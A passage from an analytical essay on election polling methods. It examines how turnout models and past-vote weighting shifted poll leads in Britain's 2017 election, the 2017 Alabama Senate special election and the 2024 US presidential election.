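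| Conservative lead, by firm and last day of interviews | Before turnout weighting | After turnout weighting | Change | Final poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB, 4 June | 6 | 9 | +3 | – |
| Ipsos MORI, 1 June | −3 | 5 | +8 | 8 |
| Panelbase, 1 June | 1 | 8 | +7 | 8 |
| YouGov, 31 May | 2 | 3 | +1 | 7 |
| Kantar, 30 May | 6 | 10 | +4 | 5 |
| ICM, 29 May | 3 | 12 | +9 | 12 |
| Survation (telephone), 27 May | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
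| ComRes, 26 May | 5 | 12 | +7 | 10 |
| Opinium, 24 May | 6 | 10 | +4 | 7 |
| Survation (online), 20 May | 10 | 12 | +2 | – |
| GfK, 14 May | 16 | 20 | +4 | – |
| BMG | – | – | – | 13 |
| Average | 5.3 | 9.7 | +4.5 | 7.9 |
| Result | | | | 2.5 |

In 2017, turnout weighting roughly doubled the Conservatives' average poll lead, from 5 points to 10 in Sturgis and Jennings's rounded figures. In 2015 it had added less than one point.

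Turnout weights change a result only if they differ from person to person and people with different weights vote differently. In 2015 most respondents said they were certain to vote, and most firms counted them in full, so the weights hardly differed. By 2017 many firms were discounting more people to bring turnout in their samples down to a realistic level. The age gap in party support had also widened, so giving young people less weight lowered Labour's share more. Sturgis and Jennings noted that the stricter methods seemed to rely on wrong turnout probabilities to compensate for samples with too many likely voters.

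They found that demographic models added an average of 5.4 points to the lead, compared with 3.7 for methods based only on what respondents said. They counted Opinium among the firms with demographic models, although Opinium told the British Polling Council that it kept only people who said they were certain to vote. Moving it to the other group barely changes the averages. The type of method mattered less than how strictly the firm applied it. Ipsos MORI's rule relied on respondents' own statements and still moved the lead by eight points.

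The standard deviation of the polls' leads fell slightly after turnout weighting, from 4.9 points to 4.5, even though the weighting added nine points to some firms' leads and nothing to others'. If the size of the adjustment had been unrelated to the starting lead, the standard deviation would have risen to about 5.7. But firms with small leads tended to make larger adjustments. Ipsos MORI, Panelbase and ICM started at three points or less and added seven to nine, while GfK started at 16 and added four. With only eleven polls, this could be chance, or the turnout rules may have discounted more people in samples with more young Labour supporters.

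In *The pollsters' experimental election*, published a week before the vote, YouGov's Anthony Wells (2017) attributed the differences between firms almost wholly to turnout. Turnout weighting does account for almost all of the gap between YouGov and ICM, whose leads were one point apart before it and nine points apart afterward. But Ipsos MORI and Kantar were already nine points apart before turnout weighting, which narrowed the gap to five. Timing also complicates the comparison, because the eleven polls span three weeks in which Labour was gaining quickly.

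Wells also reported that YouGov's latest sample implied turnout of 51% among people under 25 and 75% among those aged 65 or over, a gap of 24 points. The estimates Wells gave for the actual gap were 36 points in 2005, 23 in 2010 and 35 in 2015. A pollster that used 2015 as its guide therefore assumed a much wider gap than YouGov did, while one that used 2010 would have assumed almost the same gap.

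### The final polls and Curtice's comparison

The nine final polls in 2017 had the Conservatives on an average of 43.7% and Labour on 35.8%, a lead of 7.9 points. The result was 43.5% to 41.0%, a lead of 2.5 points. The polls were almost exactly right about the Conservatives but 5.2 points too low for Labour. Prospect's *The problem in June wasn't that the polls were wrong* (2017) lists six earlier general elections with larger errors on the lead, but this error mattered more than most because the polls did not show that the Conservatives would lose their majority.

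Curtice found that the Conservatives were only about one point ahead on average in the raw data. That lead was about 1.5 points too small, while the published lead was more than five points too large. He concluded that poor samples were not the main problem in 2017 and that the adjustments had often proved "a step too far".

Together, the adjustments added about seven points to the Conservative lead, close to the amount by which the polls had understated it in 2015. On average, the effect was much the same as adding the 2015 error to the new results, though that was not how the pollsters made the adjustments.

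Turnout weighting probably accounts for most of the 2017 error. Eight of the nine final polls came from firms in Sturgis and Jennings' table. If each firm's turnout weights had the same effect in its final poll as in the earlier one, removing them would reduce the average Conservative lead in those eight polls from 7.3 points to 2.3, almost exactly the actual lead. It would also reduce the standard deviation of the leads from 3.3 points to 1.9, which fits Wells' explanation better than the earlier polls do. This is a rough calculation, since the effects may have changed between the two polls and Labour may have gained support after the last interviews.

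It also doesn't explain YouGov's final poll. At the end of May, the firm's turnout weights had added only one point to the Conservative lead, but the lead it published then rose from three points to seven. According to The Independent's *A year ago, the opinion polls fooled us*, the final poll would have pointed to a hung parliament without adjustment. YouGov's separate MRP model of individual constituencies did forecast one.

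Survation came closest, with a one-point lead, and the BBC's *How wrong was the election polling?* contrasted its unchanged methods with the strong corrections made by ICM and ComRes. Survation's final 2017 poll used the same telephone method as the poll it held back in 2015. That method had now come close to the result twice, which makes the inquiry's suggestion that the first success was luck look somewhat weaker. This does not mean a pollster should leave its methods alone after an error, because Survation's error in 2015 was in its online poll, which had the parties level and was as wrong as the rest.

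Kantar also did fairly well, with a five-point lead, despite using age in its turnout model. It weighted its sample to match the population and the expected level of turnout at the same time, which can give likely non-voters more weight. ICM weighted its sample to the population first, then adjusted each group for its expected turnout. *Twilight of the Polls* reports that Kantar's approach worked and that ICM's increased the error. But one final poll from each firm is weak evidence. If Kantar's turnout weights still added four points to its lead, its final poll would have been slightly closer to the result without them.

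### Whether turnout patterns changed

The obvious explanation for the failure of the 2015-based models is that more young people voted in 2017. The BBC reported that YouGov's post-election estimate of turnout was 57% among people aged 18 and 19 and 59% among those aged 20 to 24, well above estimates for young voters in 2015. The number of voters also tended to rise most in places with young populations.

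Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. Polls tend to contain too many voters, especially young ones, and older residents may have cast some of the extra votes in young areas. *Twilight of the Polls* says it is unclear whether pollsters were wrong about who would vote or applied their turnout adjustments badly. These errors are hard to tell apart because, in the invented electorate, a model that assumes too little youth turnout and a model that corrects an already improved sample both give the Conservatives too large a lead.

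Sturgis favoured the first explanation when he gave evidence to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Political Polling Committee* (2020). He called it ironic that one of his inquiry's recommendations had helped make the 2017 polls worse. He said turnout patterns had changed in 2017, but he did not think turnout explained the whole error. Changing turnout patterns are also a risk for likely-voter models in the United States.

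### Why Curtice still opposed publishing raw results

Curtice did not conclude that pollsters should have published their raw figures. He noted that raw samples usually have too few young and working-class people, and that at least one of the final 2017 polls had deliberately interviewed extra people in some parts of Britain. Without weights, those areas would have counted for too much.

The accuracy of the raw average in 2017 was also partly luck. Too few young people in a sample lowers Labour's share, while too many politically engaged Labour supporters raises it, and these errors don't always cancel out. The raw average was off on the lead by 1.5 points in 2017 but by more than six in 2015. A forecaster could not have known before either election whether it would be close.

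Stephen Fisher, a member of the 2015 inquiry, told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that many of the firms with the strictest turnout weighting had undone their changes by the 2019 election. By then, people who had voted Labour in 2017 had become less likely to say so, and Fisher said the most accurate firms were those that noticed this and adjusted their past-vote weights. According to the British Polling Council's *The Performance of the Polls in the 2019 General Election*, the final polls were the most accurate since 2005, understating the Conservatives by an average of 1.4 points and overstating Labour by 0.5. The Council's *The 2024 General Election* (2024) acknowledges that the polls overstated Labour again in 2024.

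## Alabama's 2017 special election and a poll with eight results

In 2017 each British pollster chose one turnout model and published one result. That December, SurveyMonkey, a US online survey company, polled Alabama before a special election for a vacant US Senate seat. Instead of choosing one model, it applied four turnout models and two sets of weights to the same interviews and published all eight results. They ranged from a clear lead for the Democrat, Doug Jones, to a clear lead for the Republican, Roy Moore.

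### Why earlier elections were a poor guide

Alabama is one of the most Republican states. Trump had carried it by 28 points in 2016, and no Democrat had won a statewide election there since 2008, according to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *2017 Alabama Special Senate Election*. The Center for Politics reported that the governor had moved the vote from November 2018 to December 2017, so no other major contests were held at the same time. In November several women accused Moore of sexual misconduct, which he denied. One allegation, described in The Conversation's *Democrat Doug Jones wins Alabama Senate byelection in stunning upset*, involved a 14-year-old girl when Moore was 32.

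Pollsters had no obvious earlier election on which to base their turnout estimates. 270toWin's *Alabama Senate Election Tuesday; Latest Polls Favor Moore* (2017) gives turnout of 15% for the August primary, 18% for the Republican runoff and 62% for the 2016 presidential election, along with a state forecast of 20% for December. *ALSen Polling Wasn’t All Wrong; How We Did It Differently*, by the Republican polling firm Cygnal, puts the state's forecast at 25%, or just over 800,000 votes. About 1.35 million people voted, roughly two thirds more than that.

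Even with a correct turnout figure, pollsters would not have known which party's supporters would vote. Some Republicans disliked Moore enough to stay home or write in another name, as the state's senior Republican senator had pledged to do. Democrats, who were used to losing, now had a chance of winning. HuffPost's *Polls Won't Tell You Who's Going To Win The Alabama Senate Race* (2017) noted that pollsters disagreed even about whether narrowing a sample to likely voters helped Moore or Jones.

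### The eight estimates

SurveyMonkey questioned 1,559 registered voters between 30 November and 7 December and weighted them by age, race, sex, education and geography. *Alabama Senate race* (2017) describes four ways of deciding who would vote. Two used stated intention, counting either everyone who said they would certainly or probably vote, or only those who said they were absolutely certain. The other two used respondents' reported voting history. One counted people who said they had voted in the 2014 midterms, plus those who had been too young to vote then but were now certain to. The other kept everyone but gave less weight to people who tended to skip non-presidential elections.

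The company also noticed that its respondents recalled voting for Trump over Hillary Clinton by only 50% to 39%, when Trump had won Alabama by 62% to 34%. It therefore calculated every estimate a second time with past-vote weighting, which raised the weight of Trump voters by about a quarter and cut that of Clinton voters by about an eighth.

| Who counts as a voter | Lead with demographic weights | Lead with 2016 vote added |
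|---|---|---|
| Certain or probable to vote | Jones +9 (54–45) | Tie (49–49) |
| Absolutely certain to vote | Jones +6 (53–47) | Tie (49–49) |
| Voted in 2014 | Moore +3 (50–47) | Moore +10 (53–43) |
| Everyone, with irregular voters counted less | Jones +3 (50–47) | Moore +8 (52–44) |
| *All registered voters (no turnout model)* | *Jones +8 (53–45)* | *Jones +2 (49–47)* |

SurveyMonkey gave the range as Jones +8 to Moore +9. The range is one point wider at each end when calculated from the published shares, probably because the company calculated the leads before rounding. HuffPost counted ten estimates because it included the two for all registered voters.

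Adding 2016 vote to the weights moved the lead toward Moore by an average of about eight points across the four turnout models. Switching the turnout model from stated intention to voting history also moved it toward Moore by about eight points on average. The eight leads have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, more than three times that of the five Florida estimates.

Alabama was an extreme case, but turnout models can produce large differences in ordinary elections too. Pew Research Center's *Comparing the results of different likely voter models* (2016) applied 16 versions of a turnout model to one 2014 poll, and the results ranged from a two-point Democratic lead to a seven-point Republican one.

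### Voting history against stated intention

The two kinds of turnout model differed mainly in how they treated people who usually skip low-turnout elections but said they would vote in this one. A stated-intention model counts them in full, while a model based on 2014 voting leaves them out. In most US elections Republicans are at least as likely as Democrats to say they will vote, but in this poll 79% of Democrats said they were absolutely certain to vote, compared with 67% of Republicans. Moore therefore led in none of the four stated-intention estimates, and Jones led in only one of the four based on voting history.

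The same disagreement had appeared on a smaller scale a month earlier. *How polling methodology affects Ralph Northam’s lead in the Virginia governor’s race* (The Monkey Cage, 2017), by Scott Clement of *The Washington Post* and Mark Blumenthal of SurveyMonkey, compared their organisations' polls. The Democrat, Ralph Northam, led by seven or eight points among people who had already voted or were certain to. Among those who said they had voted in the previous governor's election, he led by two points in one poll and four in the other.

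On the eve of the Alabama vote, SurveyMonkey updated its estimates with more interviews, for a total of 2,203, and the results now ranged from Jones +11 to Moore +8. Readers had asked which model to believe, and SurveyMonkey's *Past vote vs. intention* advised them to discount the models based on voting history. Those models produced electorates that were 22% to 23% Black and 48% to 51% female. In Alabama's midterms since 2006, according to a large government survey that asks people whether they voted, between 24% and 27% of voters had been Black and between 52% and 56% had been women. Since Democrats seemed unusually keen to vote, SurveyMonkey expected any departure from that pattern to be toward larger Black and female shares.

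This check was useful because the company could make it before the election. But as in Florida, replacing white voters with Black voters in 1% of the electorate adds roughly one point to the Democrat's lead, so correcting a shortfall of about three points would have closed less than half of the eight-point gap between the two kinds of model. The check also did not settle whether to weight by 2016 vote. Blumenthal wrote that the shortage of Trump voters could reflect real Democratic enthusiasm or a biased sample, and the stated-intention models ranged from a tie to a nine-point Jones lead depending on that weighting choice.

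### Monmouth's three scenarios

Monmouth University's polling institute also reported more than one figure. It telephoned 546 likely voters from the voter file between 6 and 9 December and applied three turnout models, described in its report *Turnout Big Question in Senate Race* (2017).

The low-turnout model followed a typical midterm and counted only people who had voted in at least two recent elections or were extremely interested in this one. The high-turnout model resembled a presidential election and had a much younger electorate. The middle model started from a midterm but assumed unusually high turnout in Democratic areas, as had happened in Virginia the month before. It raised the share of the vote from Jefferson County, which contains Birmingham, and twelve other Democratic-leaning counties to 27%, up from the usual 24–25%.

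Monmouth also tried assigning undecided and write-in voters to a party according to their other answers, in case some people were reluctant to admit supporting Moore. The turnout percentages in the table come from the Monmouth University Polling Institute's *Monmouth University Poll Accurately Depicts Alabama Senate Race* (2017), a review from the day after the vote.

| Monmouth's model | Turnout of registered voters | Lead | Lead after assigning undecided and write-in voters |
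|---|---|---|---|
| Low turnout | 30–35% | Moore +4 | Moore +7 |
| Midterm with a Democratic surge | 35–40% | Tie | Moore +3 |
| High turnout | 55–60% | Jones +3 | Jones +1 |
| Result | About 45% | Jones +1.6 | |

Jones won by 673,896 votes to 651,972, or 49.97% to 48.34%, according to BirminghamWatch's *Jones Certified Winner of Alabama Senate Seat Despite Moore’s Objections* (2017). Turnout and Jones's lead both fell between Monmouth's middle and high scenarios. Monmouth's assumption about Democratic areas was also close. If the twelve counties are the ones where Jones did best in the belt Monmouth described, their combined share was 26.4%, based on the certified returns in the State of Alabama's *Canvass of Results* (2017).

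Assigning the undecided and write-in voters to a party made the estimates worse, and the result then fell just outside all three. In Monmouth's poll, 2% of voters planned to write in a name, and 1.7% did. Those 22,852 people outnumbered Jones's winning margin, so assigning them to a party was a consequential mistake. Monmouth's review compared the result only with the first set of leads, but before the election its director, Patrick Murray, had used both sets to conclude that Moore was more likely to win.

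The middle model's accuracy was also partly luck. Monmouth interviewed 546 people, so its margin of sampling error on the lead was about eight points, wider than the gap between its highest and lowest scenarios. SurveyMonkey's stated margin of 5.5 points on each candidate's share implies about 11 points on the lead, and a different sample could have moved all its estimates together.

### Pollsters who published one number

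Most firms gave a single result. Fox News' *Jones leads Moore by 10 points in Alabama* (2017) had the Democrat ahead, while Emerson College had Moore ahead by nine points. Ellis Insight's *Alabama* lists Moore leads of seven points from Change Research, five from Trafalgar and four from Gravis. These five polls missed the actual lead by six to 11 points. Their average, a three-point lead for Moore, was closer to the result than any single poll but had the wrong winner.

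The results from these firms spanned 19 points, as did those from SurveyMonkey's models. But some of the disagreement among the firms may have come from differences in whom they reached, not only from their turnout models. Fox's interviewers called mobile phones as well as landlines, and the people they reached on mobiles favoured Jones by 30 points. US rules prevent automated calls to mobiles, and Cygnal said that polls relying on such calls reached older, whiter and more Republican voters.

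Turnout does not fully explain SurveyMonkey's problems either. In Campaigns & Elections' *Pollsters Using Higher Turnout Showed Improved Modeling In Alabama Special*, the pollster Stefan Hankin compared results among white voters. Moore led them by 15 points in SurveyMonkey's poll, 36 in Monmouth's and 38 in the exit poll. Exit polls have errors too, but a gap this large suggests that SurveyMonkey's white respondents were too favourable to Jones, a problem that changing the racial mix of the electorate could not have corrected.

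### SurveyMonkey's review

After the vote, SurveyMonkey's *Lessons learned from 2017 Alabama, Virginia & New Jersey polling* (2017) compared its models in the three states. In all three, Democrats had been more likely than Republicans to say they were certain to vote or had already voted, by four points in New Jersey, six in Virginia and 14 in Alabama. Models based on stated intention were generally more accurate than those based on voting history. In New Jersey, the most accurate model kept only people who were certain to vote or had already voted. In Virginia, that model would have overstated Northam's lead, and including people who would "probably" vote brought the estimate within a point of the result.

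For Alabama, the company judged that the most accurate models combined stated intention with weights for 2016 vote. Both had shown a tie in the first release, 1.6 points from the result. But another model was just as close, showing Jones ahead by three. It included everyone, with less weight for irregular voters and no weighting by 2016 vote. It had too few Trump voters and too few Black voters, and these errors probably cancelled out. The closest of all ten figures, a two-point Jones lead, came from registered voters weighted by 2016 vote, with no turnout model. Because such different approaches did about equally well, the best method can't be identified from this one election.

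Past-vote weighting also had mixed results. It improved the estimates in Alabama but not in Virginia, where respondents' recalled 2016 vote already roughly matched the actual result. The New Jersey sample slightly overstated Trump's 2016 margin, while the Alabama sample had understated it. SurveyMonkey decided to keep the method as an option rather than use it everywhere.

The company's preference for stated intention also calls for some caution, because its voting-history models relied on people's memories. The Florida teams could use official records, which Pew had found improved forecasts. Records might not have solved the problem in Alabama, since Monmouth had them and its low-turnout model still put Moore four points ahead. *The Elusive Likely Voter* (2020), an academic study using US surveys since 2008, proposes a model that combines stated intention with demographics that predict both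 turnout and false claims about voting.

### Whether to publish several results

The main argument for publishing several estimates is that it discloses how much the result depends on the pollster's decisions. A reader who saw only SurveyMonkey's Jones +9 or only its Moore +10 would have had no reason to suspect that the same interviews supported the other. Before the vote, the political scientist Jonathan Bernstein wrote in Bloomberg View's *Uncertainty Doesn't Make Polling Worthless* that turnout estimates for this election would have to rest on untestable assumptions, very limited data or both. Publishing the alternatives lets readers see and judge those assumptions, as SurveyMonkey judged its own by checking its models' demographics.

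A range that includes comfortable wins for both candidates cannot be scored as a forecast, because it is consistent with either candidate winning. To turn the range into a forecast, someone has to give each model a probability, and that choice can determine the result. If all eight of SurveyMonkey's estimates are equally likely and a tie gives each candidate an even chance, Jones has a 50% chance of winning. If only the four stated-intention estimates count, his chance is 75%. Giving every model equal probability is a poor way to set the odds, because a pollster could shift them by adding another version of a model already included.

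Readers may still pick one number. Ellis Insight's summary of the final polls reported that SurveyMonkey had Jones ahead by 49% to 47% and did not mention the other estimates. Once the election result is known, a pollster can also point to whichever model came closest.

SurveyMonkey concluded that it would probably not publish eight results again, but that publishing more than one would still be useful, ideally with guidance on which seemed best. Its polls with the news site Axios the following summer did roughly this, giving a main estimate and results under the turnout model most favourable to each party. In 11 of the 13 Senate races listed in Ellis Insight's *US Senate*, the same candidate led under every scenario. In Missouri, either candidate could be five points ahead, depending on the scenario. This is much more helpful than eight unranked results because it shows in which races the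 leader depends on turnout assumptions.

Murray also opposed showing "every possible model under the sun" and preferred a realistic range. Monmouth adopted this approach in 2018, but a narrower range can easily miss the result. Before that March's special election for a Pennsylvania seat in the US House, Monmouth University Polling Institute (2018) had the Democrat, Conor Lamb, ahead by two, six or seven points, depending on turnout. He won by 0.2 points, according to RealClearPolling's *2018 Pennsylvania 18th District Special Election* (2018). The result was well within the poll's sampling error, which the three scenarios did not include.

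The polling error was larger in New Jersey's 2021 election for governor. Monmouth University Polling Institute (2021) gave the Democratic governor, Phil Murphy, a lead of eight to 14 points and noted that its models were not forecasts. He won by roughly three points, or about 85,000 votes according to The Daily Targum's *Eagleton experts address concerns about poll inaccuracy following 2021 NJ* (2021). Murray (2021), in *‘I blew it.’ Maybe it’s time to get rid of election polls*, apologised to both campaigns and to voters, and said Monmouth had missed a surge in Republican turnout. He explained that turnout models always include some people who don't vote and exclude some who do, but usually work because these errors balance out. In New Jersey, all of Monmouth's scenarios erred in the same direction.

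## One national poll reweighted before the 2024 US election

SurveyMonkey's range of estimates for Alabama included the result, but a similar exercise before the 2024 presidential election produced a range that did not. Eight days before the vote, Josh Clinton, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, weighted one national poll in several defensible ways in *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters’ decisions* (Clinton, 2024). He wanted to show how far such choices could move the margin between Kamala Harris, the Democrat, and Donald Trump. Each team in the Florida experiment had made several choices at once, whereas Clinton added his one at a time, which makes it easier to see why the margin moved.

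The poll sampled 1,924 people from an online panel who said they were registered to vote, and ran from 7 to 14 October. Clinton dropped the 3.2% who were unsure how they would vote and anyone with missing demographic information, which left 1,718. Of those, 51.6% supported Harris and 45.5% supported Trump.

| Weights | Harris lead | Harris lead with likely-voter weight added |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw result) | +6.0 | – |
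| Demographics of the 2016 electorate | +7.3 | – |
| Demographics of the 2020 electorate | +9.0 | – |
| Demographics of the 2022 electorate | +8.8 | – |
| 2020 demographics and Pew's party figures | +3.9 | +4.3 |
| 2020 demographics and Gallup's party figures | +0.9 | +1.3 |
| 2020 demographics and 2020 vote, 5% new voters | +5.2 | +5.1 |
| 2020 demographics and 2020 vote, 15% new voters | +6.7 | +6.9 |
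| Result | −1.5 | |

### Why each adjustment moved the lead

Weighting by sex, age, race, education and region raised Harris's lead whichever past electorate Clinton used. Half of his respondents were women, compared with 53% of voters in 2020, and 34% had no education beyond high school, compared with 29%. The weights therefore gave more influence to women and better-educated people, who both leaned toward Harris.

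Weekend Reading's *Why Polling Is Opinion Journalism, In One Chart* compares two other national polls, by Pew and by the *Times* and Siena, from around the start of September 2024. Harris's lead was 12 points larger among women than among men in one poll and 30 points larger in the other. The gaps between graduates and everyone else were 26 and 35 points. Based on these gaps, three more women in every hundred respondents would add roughly 0.4 to 0.9 points to her lead, and five fewer people with little education would add roughly 1.3 to 1.8. Together, these changes would account for most of the three-point rise from the raw result to the version with 2020 demographics.

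This moved the poll further from the result because the sample had a second problem that demographic weights could not fix. Even after weighting, 40% of respondents called themselves Democrats and 31% Republicans. The extra men and less educated people had offset part of that imbalance, so removing them exposed it. Errors had cancelled out similarly in the raw British polls of 2017. This isn't the usual pattern, though. *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), the AAPOR review described earlier, found that demographic weights reduced the average error.

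Clinton then weighted by party as well. Pew's benchmark survey had 33% Democrats, 32% Republicans and 35% independents, while Gallup's figures were 28%, 31% and 41%. Both targets sharply reduced the share of Democrats in the sample, which lowered Harris's lead. Per hundred voters, Gallup's target has five fewer Democrats, one fewer Republican and six more independents than Pew's. If party supporters backed their own candidate by about 80 points, as they nearly did in Siena's Florida poll, this difference should lower Harris's lead by 3.1 points, close to the actual gap of 3.0 points between the two versions.

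Gallup's target also raised independents' share of the weighted sample from about 29% to 41%, and they favoured Harris by 51% to 49%. Clinton warned that if Trump-supporting independents disliked taking polls, giving independents more weight could make the poll less accurate. A three-point shift among independents, to 48% for Harris and 52% for Trump, would have made the Gallup version match the election result almost exactly.

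To weight by past vote, Clinton had to decide what share of 2024 voters would be people who had not voted in 2020. This group made up 25% of the sample and favoured Harris by 58% to 42%, so setting its share at 15% gave her a larger lead than setting it at 5%. Among everyone else, the published figures imply a Harris lead of about five points, close to Joe Biden's 4.5-point win in 2020. Her lead in the weighted poll was therefore roughly Biden's margin plus a gain from people who had not voted in 2020.

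The likely-voter weight was based on how likely respondents said they were to vote, on a scale from 1 to 10. It moved the lead by less than half a point every time. Democrats were slightly more enthusiastic than Republicans, but enthusiasm hardly differed between Biden's voters and Trump's.

### Why every version missed on the same side

Clinton's versions of the poll spanned eight points, from Harris +0.9 to Harris +9.0. Trump won the national vote by about 1.5 points. Research World's *The US Pre-Election Polls* (2024) had put his lead at 1.6 points shortly before the count finished. The closest version missed the final margin by about 2.4 points and the furthest by about 10.5.

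For 1,718 people chosen at random, the margin of sampling error on the lead is about 4.7 points. The Gallup version's error was well within that margin, so chance could explain it. The Pew version's error was slightly outside the margin, and the raw result's error of 7.5 points was far outside.

Opinion may also have moved after mid-October. Nate Cohn, quoted in the magazine Reason, wrote on 4 November that the polls had clearly shifted toward Trump over the last few weeks. Pasek and colleagues describe the changes during October as relatively small. Even if the lead moved two points toward Trump after Clinton's interviews, Harris would have been only half a point ahead when they took place, still below all of Clinton's estimates. A late shift and bad luck together could explain the party-weighted estimates, but not those weighted only by demographics.

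A later Pew study shows what the past-vote versions got wrong. Pew used official records to check who had voted and found that 15% of Biden's 2020 supporters stayed home in 2024, compared with 11% of Trump's (ABC17 News, 2025). About 5% of Biden's supporters switched to Trump, and about 3% of Trump's switched to Harris. Applied to the 2020 result, the difference in turnout takes about 2.5 points off the Democratic lead, and the switching takes off another 2.3. Together, that is more than Biden's 4.5-point margin, even without counting new voters.

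A poll weighted to the 2020 result can capture vote switching, because it asks people how they will vote now. It can capture a difference in turnout between the two groups only if its turnout model does, and the likely-voter question in Clinton's poll showed almost no difference.

The new voters were a bigger problem. Pew found that people who had skipped 2020 and voted in 2024 favoured Trump by 54% to 42%, while those in Clinton's sample favoured Harris by 16 points. The comparison is imperfect because his group included some people who would not go on to vote. The 28-point error in their margin would add 4.2 points to the overall error if new voters made up 15% of the electorate, and 1.4 points if they made up 5%. Pasek and colleagues found that many polls had too few new voters. Giving new voters more weight in this poll made the estimate worse, because those it had sampled were unrepresentative.

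Other polls had a milder form of the same problem. Most pollsters assumed that the 2024 electorate would be spread across the country much as it had been in 2020, but turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in counties that had backed Biden.

### Why most pollsters had adopted past-vote weighting

After 2016, pollsters mostly blamed their errors on having too many college graduates in their samples. By 2024, 83% of national polls were weighted by education, up from just over half, according to a count that Brian Schaffner and Caroline Soler published on Good Authority. But many polls had already made that change by 2020, and they understated Trump's support by more than in 2016. Pollsters concluded that Trump's supporters were less willing to answer, and looked for a political variable to weight by. The share of national polls weighted by party affiliation or past vote rose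 from about a quarter in 2016 to about three quarters in 2024.

Global Strategy Group, a Democratic polling firm, began weighting by recalled presidential vote in June 2021, seven months after the 2020 election, according to its *Improving Polling Accuracy in 2025 and Beyond* (2025). The firm added controls for political engagement the following spring, after its research had linked engagement to nonresponse. By late October 2024, about two thirds of polls were weighted by recalled vote, according to *PollWatch 2024, Part VIII* (2024), an article on Electoral-vote.com.

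That article also summarises Cohn's evidence that the method would have made polls less accurate on the whole in every presidential election since 2000, by around 1.5 points in 2016 and one point in 2020. Cohn wrote in the comments on Gelman's *A question for Nate Cohn at the New York Times* (2024) that this happens because too many people claim to have voted for whoever won last time. Weighting to the official result then gives extra influence to people who say they voted for the loser. In 2004, respondents recalled choosing George W. Bush over Al Gore by seven points in 2000, although Gore had received slightly more votes nationally. Correcting for this would have put John Kerry ahead in an election that Bush won.

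This also helps explain why the method could fail in 2020 and work in 2024. In 2020 the previous winner was Trump, so the weights would have raised Biden's lead, which was already too high in the polls. In 2024 the previous winner was Biden, so the weights helped Trump, whose support polls were still understating. The 2016 election fits less well, because the weights should have helped Trump then too. But the national polls overstated Hillary Clinton's lead by only one point, and a large correction could have overshot.

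Pew Research Center gives other reasons why the older evidence may no longer apply. Before 2016, polls did not consistently understate one party, so there was no steady error for a fixed correction to remove. Most polls have also moved from the telephone to the internet, where people may find it easier to admit that they backed the loser or didn't vote.

Cohn recalculated some of his own newspaper's 2024 polls with recalled vote added. The table sets his figures beside the results.

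| State | Times/Siena lead as published | Lead with recalled vote added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Harris +4 | Trump +1 | Trump +1.7 |
| Michigan | Harris +1 | Trump +1 | Trump +1.4 |
| Wisconsin | Harris +2 | Trump +1 | Trump +0.9 |
| North Carolina | Trump +3 | Trump +6 | Trump +3.2 |
| Arizona | Trump +5 | Trump +3 | Trump +5.5 |
| Georgia | Trump +4 | Trump +6 | Trump +2.2 |

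The weighting would have made the three northern polls almost exactly right and the three southern ones worse. Over all six, the average error on the lead would have fallen from 2.3 points to 1.7. This is weak support for the method, because there are so few polls and they were taken weeks before the vote. Arizona also shows that the weighting does not always help the party that lost last time.

These shifts within single polls are much larger than the differences between pollsters. Schaffner and Soler found that polls weighted by past vote were 0.2 points better for Harris than polls that were not, after allowing for other differences in method. In Clinton's poll, weighting by past vote lowered Harris's lead by two to four points. Cohn thought the firms that adopted the method were those whose samples leaned most Democratic. If so, they needed a large correction just to reach the figures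 that other firms got without it.

The two groups of polls differed, however, in where they showed Harris's support. Political Wire's *polling decision leads to two distinct stories of election* (2024) quotes Cohn on the contrast. Polls weighted by recalled vote had Harris clearly ahead nationally and the battleground states very close, as in 2020. The other polls had her only narrowly ahead nationally but with an edge in the northern battlegrounds, a pattern more like the 2022 midterms.

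Each group was partly right. The battlegrounds were close, but the gap between them and the national vote had almost disappeared, since Trump's leads in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin were all within a point of his national lead. Split Ticket's *2024 Showed The Value Of Polling* (2024) similarly concluded a few days after the election that weighting by recalled vote improved the headline figures, but that polls relying on it generally missed how the electorate had changed.

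Polls were more accurate in 2024 than in 2020. State presidential polls in the last two weeks missed the lead by an average of 3.0 points, the smallest error since 1944, according to Pasek and colleagues. National polls overstated Harris's margin by 2.5 points, compared with 3.7 for Biden's in 2020. Past-vote weighting can't explain all of the improvement, because some firms did about as well without it.

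### How a common target makes polls agree

Suppose that 94% of each candidate's 2020 voters plan to vote for the same party again and the rest plan to switch. In one poll, 55% of the sample happen to recall voting for Biden and 45% for Trump, while in another, 48% recall voting for Biden and 52% for Trump. Before weighting, the first poll has Harris ahead by 8.8 points and the second has Trump ahead by 3.5. After both pollsters weight to the actual 2020 result, in which Biden beat Trump by 52.3% to 47.7% of the two-candidate vote, both polls have Harris ahead by 4.0 points.

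The 12-point disagreement has vanished, although neither pollster has learned anything about who will vote in 2024. If enough Biden voters stay home to make the two groups equal in size, the true lead is zero and both polls are wrong by the same four points. The 2020 result is real information that may well improve each poll. But ten polls that use it are all relying on the same piece of information, so they share any error it introduces.

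CHIP50 (2024), a survey project covering all 50 states, compared its state estimates with FiveThirtyEight's polling averages. With demographic weights alone, the estimates differed from those averages by about three points on average, and by more than five points in eight states. Adding past vote to the weights cut the average difference to 1.4 points and left no state more than five points away. The project's researchers warned that an average of polls weighted this way is increasingly an average of the pollsters' shared modelling assumptions.

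Herding, which the British inquiry suspected in 2015, also makes polls agree. It requires pollsters to look at other firms' results, whereas weighting to a common target does not. In practice, outsiders can't distinguish the two, because they see only that the published numbers are suspiciously close.

Battleground polls in 2024 showed close races more often than chance alone would predict. NBC10 Boston's *A lot of state poll results show ties* (2024), an NBC News analysis with charts by Clinton, counted 321 polls in the seven battleground states. If the races were exactly tied, about 11% of polls with the average sample of 863 people should have shown a tie, but 21% did. Chance alone should also have produced about 32 polls with leads of more than five points, but there were only nine. *PollWatch 2024, Part XIV* (2024) reports a similar calculation by the forecaster Nate Silver, who found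 that 193 of 249 battleground polls had leads within 2.5 points and put the odds of so many at one in 9.5 trillion.

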